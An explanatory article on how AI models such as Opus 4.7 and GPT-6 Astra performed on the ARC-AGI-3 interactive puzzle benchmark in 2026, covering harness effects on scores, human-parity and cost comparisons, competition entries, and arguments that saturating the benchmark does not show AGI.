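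The third kind of failure was winning a level without learning the game. Opus 4.7 won the first level of ka59 in 37 actions while mistakenly treating clicks as a way to teleport its character. The mistake did not matter until the second level, which required pushing objects and matching shapes. There the model kept clicking on targets to fill them. In ar25, it identified the mirrored movement by its fourth action and won the first level, but on the second it invented rules about punching holes.

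Opus 4.7 scored higher on the run where it had misunderstood the level (2.04% for ka59) than on the one where it had understood it (0.15% for ar25). The scoring formula implies that it needed about 1.3 times the human baseline on the ka59 level, which earned it 57% of the credit, and about 4.3 times the baseline on the ar25 level, which earned it 5%. Both were tutorial levels. These carry little weight, but low scores like those of spring 2026 came largely from them.

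### The summer of 2026

Opus 4.8 was the first model to score above 1%. In June, ARC Prize reported that it scored 1.5% at a cost of about $10,000, and observed that it treated the screen as objects and systems, while Opus 4.7 had treated it as pictures. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.78% in July, and Opus 5 scored 30.16% later that month.

Part of the earlier failure may have been forgetting, since a model can't easily build on discovering what a control does if the official software then discards its reasoning. When OpenAI let GPT-5.6 Sol keep its reasoning, the model solved all six levels of cd82. No frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. This is indirect evidence about Opus 4.7, because GPT-5.6 Sol is a newer model from another company.

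Outside developers were already reporting near-perfect scores with their own software. Zeng and colleagues reached 98.98% on the public set in July. They ran Opus 4.8 first, reran every environment that scored below 80 with the stronger Fable 5, and kept the higher score, a second chance that human testers did not get. In August, NVIDIA (2026) reported that its agent system AVO had raised Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%. The 30% matches the official semi-private score, but outside developers normally have access only to the public set, so the 30% and the 100% probably come from different environments.

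### GPT-6 Astra

On 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize published the model's results on the semi-private set. It had tested the model at six reasoning-effort settings, which control how much the model thinks before it replies. It ran each setting once with the Standard harness, where the model keeps only its own notes, and once with the Provider Adapter, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning.

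| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost | Provider Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

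The worst run with the Provider Adapter scored 34 points higher than the best run with the Standard harness, so luck in single runs can't explain the difference between the harnesses. Constantin (2026) pointed out in The Next Web article *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that this worst run had reasoning effort set to none. The model gained more from keeping its earlier reasoning than from thinking longer before each move.

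Among the Provider Adapter runs, the 1.3-point difference in overall score between high and maximum effort equals about 70 points in a single environment, so one bad game could account for all of it. Among the Standard runs, low effort scored only half as much as no effort. That gap equals full scores on nearly ten environments, so a single bad game is unlikely to have caused it. ARC Prize doesn't explain the gap.

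Higher reasoning effort often cost less. With the Standard harness, the maximum setting cost about half as much as no reasoning, probably because a model that plays badly takes more turns, each of which costs money.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, stated that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score." Many news reports compared this with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. As Constantin noted, that comparison mixes two tests, because Sol's score came from the standard harness and Astra's from the Provider Adapter. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, eight times Sol's score. For the Provider Adapter, the closest available comparison is the 38.3% that Sol scored on the public set when OpenAI turned on similar features. Astra improved greatly on Sol by either comparison, but by less than the reported 99.9% and 7.8% suggested.

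The recordings also show that Astra played differently from the models in the spring, which had identified local effects without building a theory of the game from them. Astra wrote its theory in a shorthand it made up for each environment. In s5i5, where the player changes the lengths of coloured parts, one of its notes read "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", a plan for three changes in order. In wa30, it recorded the turn number, its position, whether it was carrying anything and which way it was facing.

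In the separate PRO-LONG runs, where Astra could write and run code, it turned its theories into programs. For tu93, a maze with guards and moving patrols, it first wrote a program to find its way, then one for combat, one to predict the patrols, and a fourth to check its predictions against what happened on the screen.

### What human parity means here

ARC Prize concluded that by its measure of action efficiency, Astra had "matched and surpassed human parity." The evidence comes from the maximum-effort run with the Provider Adapter, in which Astra scored 98.6%. It beat the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and its action count for a level was on average 51.7% lower.

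The official score caps each level, so it leaves out information that these two figures contain. A model could score close to 100% by playing like a median finisher, and Astra played much better than that.

An ordinary finisher matches the baseline on roughly half of the levels. If the levels were independent, an ordinary finisher would match it on all six levels of a six-level environment about 3% of the time, compared with 78% at Astra's rate.

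How Astra compares with good players depends on how much people's action counts vary. If they typically differ from the median by a factor of 1.5 to 2, as in the earlier estimates, a player who, like Astra, needs about half the baseline number of actions would be ahead of roughly 80% to 95% of the people who completed the level. Astra would also comfortably beat the second-best of ten people, which was the baseline at launch, if the factor is 1.5, and would be about level with that person if it is 2.

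This run therefore seems to have done better than a typical person would. The baseline excludes people who gave up, and the average tester would probably have scored only about 50% on the public set. Astra's 62.7% with the Standard harness may already have been above the average person's score, if the hidden environments aren't much easier for people than the public ones.

ARC Prize's policy is to use a single run rather than average several. This does not weaken the parity claim much. If the 96.0% refers to the semi-private set, it covers about 400 levels, and chance would shift it by only about two points either way, or somewhat more because levels in the same environment are similar. Errors in the human baselines are also too small to eliminate a lead of this size. A second run could still give different results on a few environments, and the claim applies only to the Provider Adapter,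 because ARC Prize published no such efficiency figures for the Standard runs.

The claim also covers only actions, not thinking time or money. It compares the model with people who had no written notes and only one try.

### The prediction that failed

The parity result contradicted the ARC Prize Foundation's expectation that efficiency would continue to separate people from AI. In September, the Foundation admitted that this held only for brute-force approaches, not for frontier models that have grasped the mechanics.

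The test's cutoff partly explains the pattern of efficient play or failure. A model is stopped at five times the human action count, so a level it would have won at ten times the human count is recorded as a failure. But the cutoff can't explain why Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96.0% of levels, since it could have used up to five times the baseline and still been credited with a completion.

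Partial understanding doesn't seem to be enough for efficient play. Opus 4.7 had the right idea about mirrored movement in ar25 almost immediately but still needed several times as many actions as people. One possible reason is that exploration in these games takes only a handful of actions once a model knows which few things to test, and the rest is planning, which models had been good at for some time. ARC Prize doesn't offer this explanation, and its data don't separate exploration from execution.

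### What people and models cost

ARC Prize also compared costs. It paid participants $115 for a 90-minute session in which they attempted about nine environments, or $12.78 per attempt before the $5 bonuses. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 environments, or $342 per environment, about 27 times the base pay for a human attempt.

The human cost figure is too low for a fair comparison. The published totals imply about six counted attempts per person rather than nine, which raises the fee to $19 per attempt. People also failed more often than they succeeded, while Astra solved everything. At the public set's 42% success rate, and including the bonus, each environment solved by a person cost between $35 and $51, so Astra was roughly seven to ten times as expensive.

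Even a full panel of ten people cost less than Astra. Their fees for attempting one environment came to about $130 to $190, plus a few bonuses, and the Foundation could expect at least two of them to solve it. These figures exclude the cost of the testing centre and its staff. Astra's cost is based on retail prices, which may be well above or below what OpenAI spent.

ARC Prize then tried a second comparison, based on energy. It assumed that a brain uses 20 watts and that electricity costs $0.20 per kilowatt-hour:

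$$0.020 \text{ kW} \times 1.5 \text{ h} \times \$0.20/\text{kWh} = \$0.006$$

That is 0.6 cents per session, or about 0.067 cents for each of nine environments. Astra's $342 is half a million times as much.

ARC Prize calls brain energy a closer proxy for comparison with AI than the fee, which mostly pays for a person's time. But the $342 is a retail price that covers chips, buildings and staff as well as electricity. A proper comparison would need the electricity that OpenAI's computers used during the run, which ARC Prize doesn't give. The brain would probably still use far less energy, but these figures aren't enough to calculate the ratio.

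### Newer models and the 2026 competition

By December, three companies had models with high scores, according to Faisal.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 81.2% | Not reported |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google DeepMind) | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Scores with the Provider Adapter now leave almost no room to tell strong models apart. The Standard harness still separates them clearly, although it partly measures how well a model takes notes. The best Standard score rose by 18.5 points in the three months after the first Astra results.

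The prize competition uses the fully private environments. Entries run on limited hardware without internet access, so the models behind the official scores can't take part. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56%. The same team's StochasticGoose had won the 2025 preview with 12.58%, though the environments and scoring rules have changed since then.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition system that scored 75.56 on the ARC-AGI-3 public leaderboard. It used an openly available language model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, compressed to run on a single graphics card for nine hours. The agent tested its guesses in short batches of actions and kept files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts. Frieder attributes the result to a combination of many design and training choices. The score is higher than the winner's, but the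 final ranking uses a separate private leaderboard, so the two scores aren't directly comparable.

These entrants built their systems specifically for ARC-AGI-3, a practice the Foundation doesn't allow for official model scores. Their results are weaker evidence of general ability than Astra's, but they show how little computing power competent play now needs. At launch, frontier models scored below 1%. Less than nine months later, a system running on one graphics card probably outscored the average human tester, again assuming that the hidden environments are no easier for people than the public ones.

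Faisal reports that the $700,000 Grand Prize for ARC-AGI-3 remains unclaimed. Alexis Fox and colleagues won first place in the competition's paper track for a method that lets a model search its complete history with code. Fox had also worked on the Duke harness, which the Foundation cited at launch as an example of why engineered harnesses are a poor measure of progress towards AGI. The award is consistent with that view, since the Foundation had always called harness research valuable in its own right.

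### Why a perfect score doesn't prove AGI

OpenAI presented Astra as the start of the AGI era. ARC Prize called the results a major milestone but declined to call the model an AGI. It recalled its warning at launch that saturating the benchmark would not be proof of AGI.

Its main reason is that the environments are narrow. Their rules are deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and every level has a fixed goal. A player who has worked out the rules can plan the rest with certainty and finds out at once whether the plan worked. Few tasks outside games are like that. ARC Prize's definition of an AGI covers every skill a person can acquire, and 135 puzzle games test only a small part of those, so passing them isn't enough to show that a model is an AGI, although failing them shows that it isn't.

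ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness, which no model has done yet. This is a weaker reason, because the human testers could all carry their train of thought from one move to the next.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about language models, reached a similar verdict on launch day. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the result "great and impressive" but no proof of AGI. He was pleased that the model built symbolic models of its surroundings, something he had advocated for years, and thought the key question was how robust this ability is. He expected Astra to do best where a computer can check the answer and to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world.

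Later evidence partly supports Marcus. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work. None of them, including the model that had scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. Employees have usually had months to learn the job, though, so the test differs from ARC-AGI-3, where players meet each game for the first time. Neither Marcus nor Hong disputes that Astra used fewer actions than people.

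The Foundation is working on a successor to ARC-AGI-3. In September, ARC Prize was considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems. Faisal reports that the Foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, with tasks that can't be solved by applying known ideas.
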